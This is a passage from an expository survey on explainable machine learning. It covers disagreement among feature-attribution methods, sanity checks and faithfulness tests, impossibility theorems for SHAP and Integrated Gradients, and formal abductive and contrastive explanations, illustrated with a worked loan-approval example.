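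Defenders reply that the two averages suit different questions. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two disagreeing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the choice depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. The reply works well for the second lender. A refused borrower who asks which facts the rule uses should hear that it ignores history, while an analyst who asks which facts help to predict the decision should hear that history is as informative as the default record. The reply works less well for a complicated trained model, where the marginal average mixes the model's outputs for real cases with whatever it outputs for impossible ones.

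Programs that share the name SHAP can compute different averages, which adds to the confusion. SHAP is defined with conditional averages, but Kumar and colleagues note that Kernel SHAP computes marginal ones in practice. The original Tree SHAP estimates conditional averages, but it still gives 0 to a feature that no tree uses, because the trees hold no information about that feature. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the marginal version of Tree SHAP by default and discussing the conditional version where features are closely linked.

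### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. They compared which features came top, in what order and with what sign, rather than the sizes of the attributions, which 24 of them thought were not comparable across methods. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

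From these interviews, Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-*k* lists) / *k*.

Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to have the same position in both explanations, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order all the features or a chosen set. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

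They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. One of the models was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Too little sampling can't explain this, because they increased the number of samples until the attributions settled and calculated Kernel SHAP from all 128 sets of features. Feature agreement was higher, but they measured it on the top five of seven features, where any two lists must share at least three. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

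For photographs, agreement between methods depended heavily on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of similar pixels, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Sarpong and Commey object that many of these comparisons involve methods that compute different quantities and so should not be expected to agree. The COMPAS results partly support them. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs did not agree well. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure the effect of a small change in a feature. The other two multiply such an effect by the feature's value or by its distance from a reference. Even in a linear formula, the feature with the largest coefficient need not make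 the largest contribution.

This explanation doesn't help someone who has two conflicting charts and doesn't know why they conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed, and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly another third were that the explanation matched their intuition, which is a poor guide to faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but it gives little reason to think that practitioners have a reliable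 procedure.

One response is to train models for which the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### Testing attributions against the model

If an attribution describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways on saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as pictures. First, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels.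 That network could only guess on new pictures, so its maps should have looked different from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses the gradient at a network's last convolutional layer to mark the regions that matter for a class. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model.

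Integrated Gradients had mixed results, although Sarpong and Commey's summary lists it as passing. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The attributions' absolute values stayed correlated with the originals, but the correlation between signed values fell to zero almost at once. This is largely because the method multiplies by the input. For a white digit on a black background, with black as the reference, the background gets zero attribution whatever the network computes, so the digit's shape always shows. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst judging by eye could mistake the map of a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

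Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the parameter test depend on the pictures used. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so a map had to highlight the right object rather than just trace the only one there. On these tasks, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

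Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the parameter test to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions were what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the network's parameters to generate random numbers would also produce a new map whenever the parameters changed, and its maps would explain nothing. Sarpong and Commey therefore treat the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

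Deletion and insertion tests check the ranking more directly, by removing or restoring the top-ranked features and measuring the change in the output. For the applicant with three yeses, removing income takes the output to 0, and removing more features can't lower it further, so a deletion test can't check the order of the remaining features. These tests also have a more general problem. Removing pixels makes a picture unlike the training pictures, and the output may fall for that reason even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

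Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining to deal with this. In their test, which Sarpong and Commey describe, researchers remove the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model, and check whether its accuracy falls further than it does after removing random features. The new model is trained on data with the gaps, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain a fall. But each measurement requires a full round of training, and the test examines a different model from the one being explained. If researchers removed the default record from the second lender's data, a retrained model would use account history instead and make no extra errors. The test would rate the record as unimportant, although the original rule can't work without it.

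How well an attribution method scores depends heavily on the test. Besides deletion and insertion, the 2026 comparison by Murphy and Shrestha measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the labelled object. With ResNet-50, SmoothGrad put 57% there, Integrated Gradients 52% and plain gradients 49%. Another test removed random sets of pixels and measured how well their summed attributions predicted the change in the output. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Integrated Gradients scored 0.02, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients were indistinguishable from 0. The object measure is also a questionable test of faithfulness, because a faithful map would score low if the classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

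Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one faithfulness measure was often ranked lowest by another. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* similarly argues that, for tabular data, the number of available measures leaves users unsure how to proceed. Bastings and colleagues inserted known shortcuts into texts, such as a word that gives away the label, confirmed that the trained model used them, and checked whether each method ranked them near the top. This gives firmer evidence because the model is known to use the shortcut, though a method that finds a planted word may still miss subtler patterns. Researchers have also found that people can deliberately manipulate attributions, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence when its supplier has an interest in the result.

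### Reporting an attribution

Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that rely on attributions. Three items define the question: which model and which output the attribution explains, what counts as a feature and how any picture was processed for display, and what the reference is. Four describe the calculation:

- how the method fills in missing features
- which path or orders it uses
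- which mathematical properties it satisfies
- how many samples it took and how much the results vary between runs

The last three concern evidence. Authors should report at least one randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could affect their case.

For the loan applicant, one sentence can cover much of the checklist: "These are exact Shapley values for the approve-or-refuse output, computed over three yes/no features, with the whole population as the reference and the features treated as independent." From that sentence, a reader can reproduce the attributions 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083, and can see that these values would not suit a town where history duplicates the default record. The checklist doesn't fix a badly chosen reference, but it lets a reader notice the choice.

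They also propose a procedure for conflicting attributions. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. The next steps are to compare the methods' references and their ways of filling in missing features, and then to check each result against a run with more samples. The analyst should report that the methods disagree only if all of these match. The applicant's income scores of 0.458 and 0.667 fail at the second step, because one is calculated relative to the whole population and the other relative to an applicant with three noes. If two runs of the same sampling method with the same settings rank the applicant's features differently, the likely cause is too few samples.

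## What can attributions not reveal about a complex model?

An exact Shapley value with a stated reference can still mislead someone who wants to know what changing a feature would do. A positive attribution for income doesn't imply that a higher income would raise the score, even if income is the model's only feature.

Suppose a lender scores applicants only on income, *x*, which is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and spread evenly over that range. Model A's score is *x*. Model B's score is 0.25 when *x* is below 0.5 and 1.25 − ⅔*x* otherwise. Model C's score is 0.75 when *x* is below 0.5 and *x* otherwise. All three models give 0.75 to an applicant with *x* = 0.75. Because income is the only feature, her SHAP value is her score minus the model's average score.

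| Model | Score at *x* = 0.75 | Average score | SHAP value | Score at *x* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.85 |

Models A and B give her the same score and the same SHAP value, but earning more would help her under A and hurt her under B. Models A and C treat everyone in the upper half identically, yet her income has a SHAP value of 0.25 under A and zero under C. People do draw the conclusions that this table rules out. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

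### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that examples like these exist around any case, for every attribution method with two properties:

- Complete: the attributions add up to the model's output for the case minus its average output over the reference.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be for that feature's function alone.

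Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions on the model, and so does SHAP with marginal averaging. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional averaging but did not prove one.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes as feature *j* moves within a distance δ of its present value. She has two possibilities in mind, such as "rising" and "falling", and she chooses between them after seeing only the attributions. She may toss a coin if she likes. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "rising", taken for whichever rising model gives her the most trouble. Her sensitivity is the same thing for falling models. The theorem states that

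specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin scores ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that the reference includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions do reveal the direction. The theorem also doesn't apply to the loan rule, because its three yes/no features can't vary continuously.

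The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour for feature *j* within δ of its present value and any chosen attribution φ. The model ignores the other features, follows the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood, and follows a straight line on one side of it. By linearity and completeness, the attribution of *j* is the model's output for the case minus its average output. Changing the line's slope changes the average but not the output for the case, so some slope makes the attribution exactly φ. (In model B, the constant score below one half serves this purpose.) A model that rises in the neighbourhood and one that falls there can therefore have the same φ. Their attributions are identical, so the user answers "rising" with the same probability *p* for both. She is right about the rising model with probability *p* and about the falling one with probability 1 − *p*, and these add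 up to 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to three tasks. The first and simplest is telling whether the output is sensitive to a small change in a feature. The second is recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve her score more. The third is finding spurious features, for example by checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted disease.

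Plain gradients are linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they succeed at the first task when changes are small enough. At *x* = 0.75 the gradient is 1 for model A and −⅔ for model B, which gives the direction of each model's response. It doesn't give the effect of a larger change, because the slope may reverse along the way. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model over some neighbourhood, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the error. SHAP's neighbourhood extends as far as its reference, so the model's score for an applicant with no income can affect the attribution for one with a high income.

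A worst-case theorem might matter little if the bad models were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a family of models too simple for the theorem to cover, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. With *n* = 2, *x* = 1 and a reference whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. These have opposite signs when *a* lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

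### Running the model instead

They propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. An applicant who wants to know what the model would output for an income of 0.85 needs one more run, which gives 0.85 under A and 0.68 under B.

To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature anywhere within a range δ, an analyst can try *n* random values and see whether the output ever changes. This never accuses an insensitive model. It can miss a sensitive one if the output changes only in a narrow spot, so Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit *L* on the model's steepness. They give the probability of catching a model whose output changes by at least ε as

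1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Ten watermark pixels require roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%, which is still feasible for a small model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still fail under the same limit on steepness, because the proof also holds for gentle slopes.

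Direct testing requires somebody to suspect the watermark first. Attributions were attractive partly because they might expose faults nobody had thought of, as LIME did with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training data, confirmed that the models relied on them, and asked whether explanations would reveal this to a user who didn't know what to look for. They concluded that the explanations may not do so.

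### Which explanations narrow down the possible models?

The impossibility theorem starts from a particular question about a feature. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether an explanation adds anything to what a person already knows.

Günther and colleagues begin with the set of models that a person considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three or less. Once she learns the prediction for a case *x*₀, she can discard every model that predicts something else there. Once she also learns the explanation, she can discard every model for which that explanation would be wrong. They call the explanation informative if discarding these models leaves a less complex set.

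An explanation must do more than rule out a few models. A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at *x*₀ is zero therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly at *x*₀, and the remaining trees are as varied as before. The definition also excludes an explanation that simply repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful but useless.

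For complexity they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw *n* cases at random and toss a coin for each, writing σ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then pick the model in the set whose outputs best match the tosses, and average the result over many repetitions:

*R*ₙ(*F*) = average of [ the largest value, over models *f* in the set *F*, of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ].

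If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of models that can match any sequence of tosses has complexity 1. A set with a single model has complexity 0, because the tosses are as likely to disagree with its outputs as to agree with them. A set containing only "approve everyone" (+1) and "refuse everyone" (−1) has complexity 0.5 for two applicants. Half the time the two tosses are the same, so one of the models matches both and scores 1. Otherwise each model matches only one toss, and both score 0.

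#### Gradients

Gradients are not informative over the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. If we add (*x* − *x*₀)² × *h*(*x*) to model A, where *x*₀ = 0.75 and *h* is any smooth function, the prediction at *x*₀ is still 0.75 and the gradient is still 1, because the added term and its slope are both zero there. Everywhere else, we can choose *h* to produce almost any output. For example, setting *h*(0.85) = −65 lowers the score at 0.85 from 0.85 to 0.2. So for any result of the coin tosses for the *n* cases, some model with the right gradient matches them as well as any model without it, and the complexity stays the same.

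The trick depends on bending the curve sharply. If the slope can't change by more than β per unit of *x*, then at a distance *d* from *x*₀ the output stays within ½β*d*² of the straight line that the gradient describes. With β = 1, the score at 0.85 must lie between 0.845 and 0.855. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative when both the size of the model's slope and the rate at which it changes are limited. Limiting the size alone isn't enough. Knowing that the model stays very close to a straight line isn't enough either, because a curve with tiny, steep ripples can also stay close to a line, and its gradient at one point describes only a ripple.

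An explanation is "informative" here if it reduces the complexity at all. With β = 100, the gradient is still informative by this definition, but the score at 0.85 could be anything from 0.35 to the maximum. Günther and colleagues leave open how small β must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

#### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP values can also be uninformative, even though they depend on the model's behaviour far from the case *x*₀. With marginal averaging, they depend only on the overall average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with *x*₀. When features are continuous, a random case almost never shares one. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each of the *n* cases in its own tiny leaf, match any coin tosses there, and set its other outputs to give the required SHAP values. A tree of limited depth can't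 always do both, because matching enough cases uses up all its leaves, so SHAP values are informative for shallow trees.

Günther and colleagues also studied anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies, and its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the case. For the loan applicant, "steady income" is an anchor with precision 75%, and "steady income and no past default" is a perfect anchor, with precision 100%. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision. A strong counterfactual is the nearest such input, so no smaller change would alter the decision. Programs used in practice search for a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, so their counterfactuals are weak.

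| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limited slope and limited bending |
| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| imperfect anchor | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| weak counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
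| perfect anchor | | a tree of any depth |
| strong counterfactual | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals stay informative because each fixes the decision throughout a region. Günther and colleagues show that a developer can similarly strengthen a gradient by attesting that it is locally stable. The explanation then consists of the gradient at *x*₀, a radius *r*, and a number δ such that the gradients at any two points within *r* of *x*₀ differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. For model A, a gradient of 1 with *r* = 0.1 and δ = 1 gives the same narrow range of 0.845 to 0.855 for the score at 0.85, without assuming anything about how the model curves elsewhere.

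The recipient then has to trust the attestation or check it. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies auditors who collect many decisions with their explanations and look for inconsistencies. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed, and these indicate that such audits are hard.

### Do the theorems describe trained models?

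The functions in these proofs are constructed to make attributions fail, and training may never produce similar ones. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and took 20 test cases. They varied each feature they examined by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at both tasks on almost every dataset. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data. The researchers suggest this may be because those networks had learned fairly simple functions.

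On images, every method performed about as well as random guessing. I would put less weight on that half of the experiment because its features were single pixels, which few users would ask about.

The tabular results are harder to dismiss, and they make the worst-case objection a weak defense of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, at least for these two tasks.

The reliability of explanations may also vary within one trained model. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, report that explanations become unstable and unfaithful where the model has high epistemic uncertainty, meaning it has learned too little to place its decision boundary well. They propose using that uncertainty, which takes little computation to estimate, as a warning sign.

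Günther and colleagues show that explanations become informative once the set of possible models is small enough, so they can accept that training favours simple functions. But someone has to establish that the model belongs to the smaller set and tell the recipient. Without this assurance, they argue, current local explanations provide no tangible information about a complex model. They doubt that such explanations are suitable for high-risk uses, including under the EU's AI Act.

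"No tangible information" is stronger than their definition supports. Suppose 99% of the applicants who satisfy an anchor's rule get approved. The anchor counts as uninformative when trees can have any depth, because for any *n* applicants some deep tree refuses them all and still approves 99% overall. But once the lender has fixed its model, an applicant drawn at random from those who satisfy the rule has a 99% chance of approval, which most people would call information. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) come closer to this intuition in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. Their measures of faithfulness depend on the distribution of cases the model is used on, and they work out how many cases an analyst needs to estimate these measures.

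Another objection is that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to reveal the rest of the model. In additive models, SHAP values give exactly how far each feature's contribution lies above or below its average, but Günther and colleagues prove that the values are still uninformative if the separate curves can be arbitrarily complicated. They reply to the objection that all practical methods examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, so it is fair to ask what the result reveals about those inputs. They add that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. That doesn't follow from the definition alone, because two facts can be useless separately and useful together. It does hold for gradients, because multiplying the added term by a further squared factor for each explained case leaves all the known predictions and gradients unchanged.

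*Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and Luxburg), which shares two authors with that paper, defends a more modest use of explanations. It argues that explanations are statistics of complicated functions and that users should interpret them as carefully as any other statistic. An average income describes a group without revealing anyone's salary. Similarly, a SHAP value of 0.25 correctly indicates that the applicant's score is 0.25 above average, and it becomes misleading only when she takes it as advice to earn more.

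*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom used feature attribution. About 44% said that explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said moderately. But 44% also said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The respondents' positive reports are therefore weak evidence that the explanations were right.

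## What can logic guarantee about a prediction?

An anchor is perfect if its rule has no exceptions, but testing a sample of inputs can't prove this. Researchers in formal explainability use logic solvers and verification programs, which search for an exception and can prove that there is none.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this prediction?" Write *v* for the case and *f* for the model. A set *X* of features guarantees the prediction if

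for every input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*).

*X* is an abductive explanation if it guarantees the prediction and removing any of its features would break that guarantee. For the applicant with three yeses, steady income and either one of the other two features guarantee approval. Income alone doesn't guarantee it, and neither do the other two features together. Her approval therefore has two abductive explanations, {income, default record} and {income, history}.

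A contrastive explanation answers the question "why not the other decision?" A set *Y* of features can overturn the prediction if

there is an input *x* with *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*v*) and *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* outside *Y*.

A set of features *Y* is a contrastive explanation if changing those features can change the prediction and no smaller part of *Y* is enough to do so. This applicant would lose the loan if her income answer alone changed, or if both her default record and her history changed. Her contrastive explanations are therefore {income} and {default record, history}.

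A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a family, and it is minimal if every member is needed. The abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other because each family consists of the other's minimal hitting sets. The two contrastive explanations have exactly two minimal hitting sets, {income, default record} and {income, history}. Each hits both explanations, and would miss one if either feature were removed. The minimal hitting sets of the two abductive explanations are {income} and {default record, history}.

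This always works, because a set *X* fails to guarantee the prediction exactly when changing the remaining features can change the prediction. Those remaining features then include a whole contrastive explanation, so *X* contains none of its features. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, trace this duality to Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults, and note that programs use it to list all the explanations of a prediction.

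### Dropping features one at a time

To find one abductive explanation, a program starts with all the features and tries dropping each in turn. Each time, a solver checks whether the prediction could change if the dropped features took any values while the others keep theirs. If it could, the program puts back the feature it just dropped.

For the applicant with three yeses, suppose the program tries removing history first. The lender can't refuse anyone with steady income and a clean default record, so history stays out. It could refuse someone if it knew only that they had steady income, so the program puts the default record back. It could also refuse someone if it knew only that they had a clean default record, so the program puts income back too. It returns {income, default record}. If the program had tried removing the default record first, it would have returned {income, history}.

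The result is minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped from it, but it may not be the smallest explanation. For an applicant with three noes, {default record, history} and {income} each guarantee refusal. A program returns the larger set if it tries to drop income first and the smaller set if it tries to drop income last.

A single prediction can also have a huge number of explanations. Suppose a lender records twenty yes/no features and approves anyone with at least ten yeses. An applicant with twenty yeses has 184,756 abductive explanations of ten features each. They are all correct, and there is no logical reason to show her one rather than another.

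How much computation the method needs depends on how hard it is to check whether a set of features guarantees the decision. For a monotone model such as the loan rule, the check takes one run of the model. To test whether a set guarantees approval, the program sets every other feature to "no" and checks whether the lender still approves. For a decision tree, it checks whether any branch that ends in a different decision is compatible with the fixed features. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) also lists naive Bayes classifiers among the tractable models. It adds that the problem is hard in theory for random forests, but that solvers often find abductive explanations for them quickly in practice.

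### Neural networks

For neural networks, answering even one solver query is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Explaining a prediction for a thousand-pixel image takes about a thousand such queries.

Verification programs save time by calculating ranges instead of exact outputs. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a small network that has three inputs. They fix the second and third inputs at 1 and let the first vary between 0 and 1. One neuron adds the third input to twice the sum of the first two, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives a score between 15 and 22 for one class and between 46 and 55 for the other. These ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs guarantee the prediction.

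The method first merges neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network with wider ranges. Any guarantee proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the program looks for an input that changes the original network's prediction. If it can't find one, it splits some merged neurons and tries again. The method cut computing time by 36% to 56% on three image datasets.

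| Pictures | Average time per explanation | Largest change allowed per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2 minutes | 0.01 |
| small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20 minutes | 0.001 |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2.8 hours | 0.01 |

The photograph network was the largest of the three, with about 4.2 million weights, far fewer than the ResNet's 50 million parameters. The explanations were also long. When Bassan and colleagues set time limits, explanations still averaged 204 of 784 pixels for the digits and 308 of 1,024 for the photographs.

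Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) report in *FAME* what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet-type network. The network, ResNet-2B, is a compact model designed for testing verification programs and trained to resist small changes to its input. Their method frees many pixels at once, which isn't safe if each pixel has only been tested separately. Similarly, the loan applicant would still get the loan without her clean record or without her long history, but not without both. FAME therefore calculates the most each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead, and frees pixels only while the total stays within that lead. If the lead is 10 and three pixels could reduce it by 2, 7 and 3, the program can free the first and third but not all three.

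On one digit network, FAME followed by an exact check kept 114 of 784 pixels and took 34 seconds. VERIX+, an earlier method, kept 160 and took 57 seconds. But on one of the two traffic-sign networks, FAME's explanations were slightly longer.

All these guarantees cover only small changes to the free pixels, and this restriction matters more than the length of the explanations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The limit of 0.001 for the photographs is smaller than that, so the guarantee covers no other 8-bit picture. Bassan and colleagues chose the low limit because the network was not very robust. If instead no small change anywhere in the picture can alter the prediction, the abductive explanation is the empty set. These results therefore show which pixels the prediction's stability depends on, but they don't explain why the network classified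 the image as a seven.

### Anchors and other rules with exceptions

Anchors take much less computation to find because they allow exceptions. The program runs the model on random inputs that satisfy a candidate rule, estimates the rule's precision, and accepts the rule if the estimate is high enough. With a 95% threshold, the program would reject the rule "steady income" for the loan applicant, because its precision is only 75%, and add a second condition.

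Bassan and colleagues checked the rules that the Anchors program produced for 100 pictures from each collection. Anchors took about a second or less per picture, but its rules guaranteed the prediction for only 25% of digits, 3% of photographs and 17% of traffic signs. The test is strict, because a rule with one exception in a thousand fails it, but it shows that users shouldn't read an anchor as a guarantee.

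Accepting exceptions can still be sensible if it makes the rule shorter. Koriche and colleagues cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind, and point out that even the smallest abductive explanation may be far longer. They propose limiting the rule to *k* conditions and minimising its error, which is one minus its precision.

Finding the best short rule is hard even for a single decision tree. Koriche and colleagues therefore collect a sample of the model's outputs and use a constraint solver to find the rule that fits the sample best. They report that this produces more precise rules than Anchors does, in reasonable time. Their theoretical guarantee covers the error averaged over many cases, so the rule given to a particular applicant may still be unreliable.

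### Ruling out impossible inputs

The guarantees for the loan rule cover all eight combinations of answers, whether or not they occur. Suppose everyone with steady income also has a clean record or a long history. The rule rejects applicants with steady income only if they have neither, and no such applicant exists. Steady income alone therefore guarantees approval, and {income} replaces both of the longer abductive explanations. The contrastive explanation {default record, history} disappears, because changing both answers would produce an applicant who cannot exist.

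*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) found that this kind of background knowledge substantially shortens abductive explanations and speeds up the search for them, but lengthens contrastive ones. Both effects appear in the town where a clean record always comes with a long history and a past default always comes with a short one. One example is a refused applicant there who has a steady income but a no for every other feature.

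| Inputs considered possible | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| all combinations | {default record, history} | {default record}, {history} |
| only those found in the town | {default record}, {history} | {default record, history} |

If we ignored the constraint, we would tell her that a clean record alone would have got her the loan. That is true under the rule, but nobody in the town has both a clean record and a short history. With the constraint, the contrastive explanation is longer and describes a change that could occur.

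The two short abductive explanations now cover the same people, so listing both is redundant. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes comparing explanations by the possible inputs they cover and keeping only one from each equivalent group. This shortens the list considerably when many features depend on one another. The choice within a group still matters to a reader, because being told "you defaulted" is quite different from being told "your account is new".

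Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the constraint it depends on. If a lender inferred from past data that everyone with steady income has at least one of the other two features, an applicant with steady income but neither of those features will be refused despite the guarantee. Assuming instead that every combination of inputs is possible makes the proof safe, but that assumption is usually false.

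### Should a logically irrelevant feature get any credit?

A feature is logically relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. By the hitting-set duality, it also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to overturn it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values are misleading because they can give irrelevant features credit, sometimes more than they give relevant ones.

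The loan rule shows a mild case. For a refused applicant with a clean record and a long history but no steady income, the only abductive explanation is {income}. Her Shapley values are −0.458 for income and 0.042 for each of the other two features, even though changing those two could not have reversed the refusal.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a more serious example, in which the irrelevant feature ranks first. The model has four features, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if the fourth is 1 and exactly one of the other three is 0. It is like an alarm that sounds if it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors has failed. The case to explain is the alarm's silence when it is switched on and all three sensors are working.

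If all three sensors work, the alarm is silent whether it is on or off, but two working sensors are not enough to guarantee silence. The only abductive explanation is therefore the set of three sensors, and the switch is irrelevant. To find the switch's Shapley value, we treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely and reveal the features in random order, so the switch is equally likely to come first, second, third or last.

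| Sensors already known to work | Average output before revealing the switch | After revealing that it is on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| one | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| two | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

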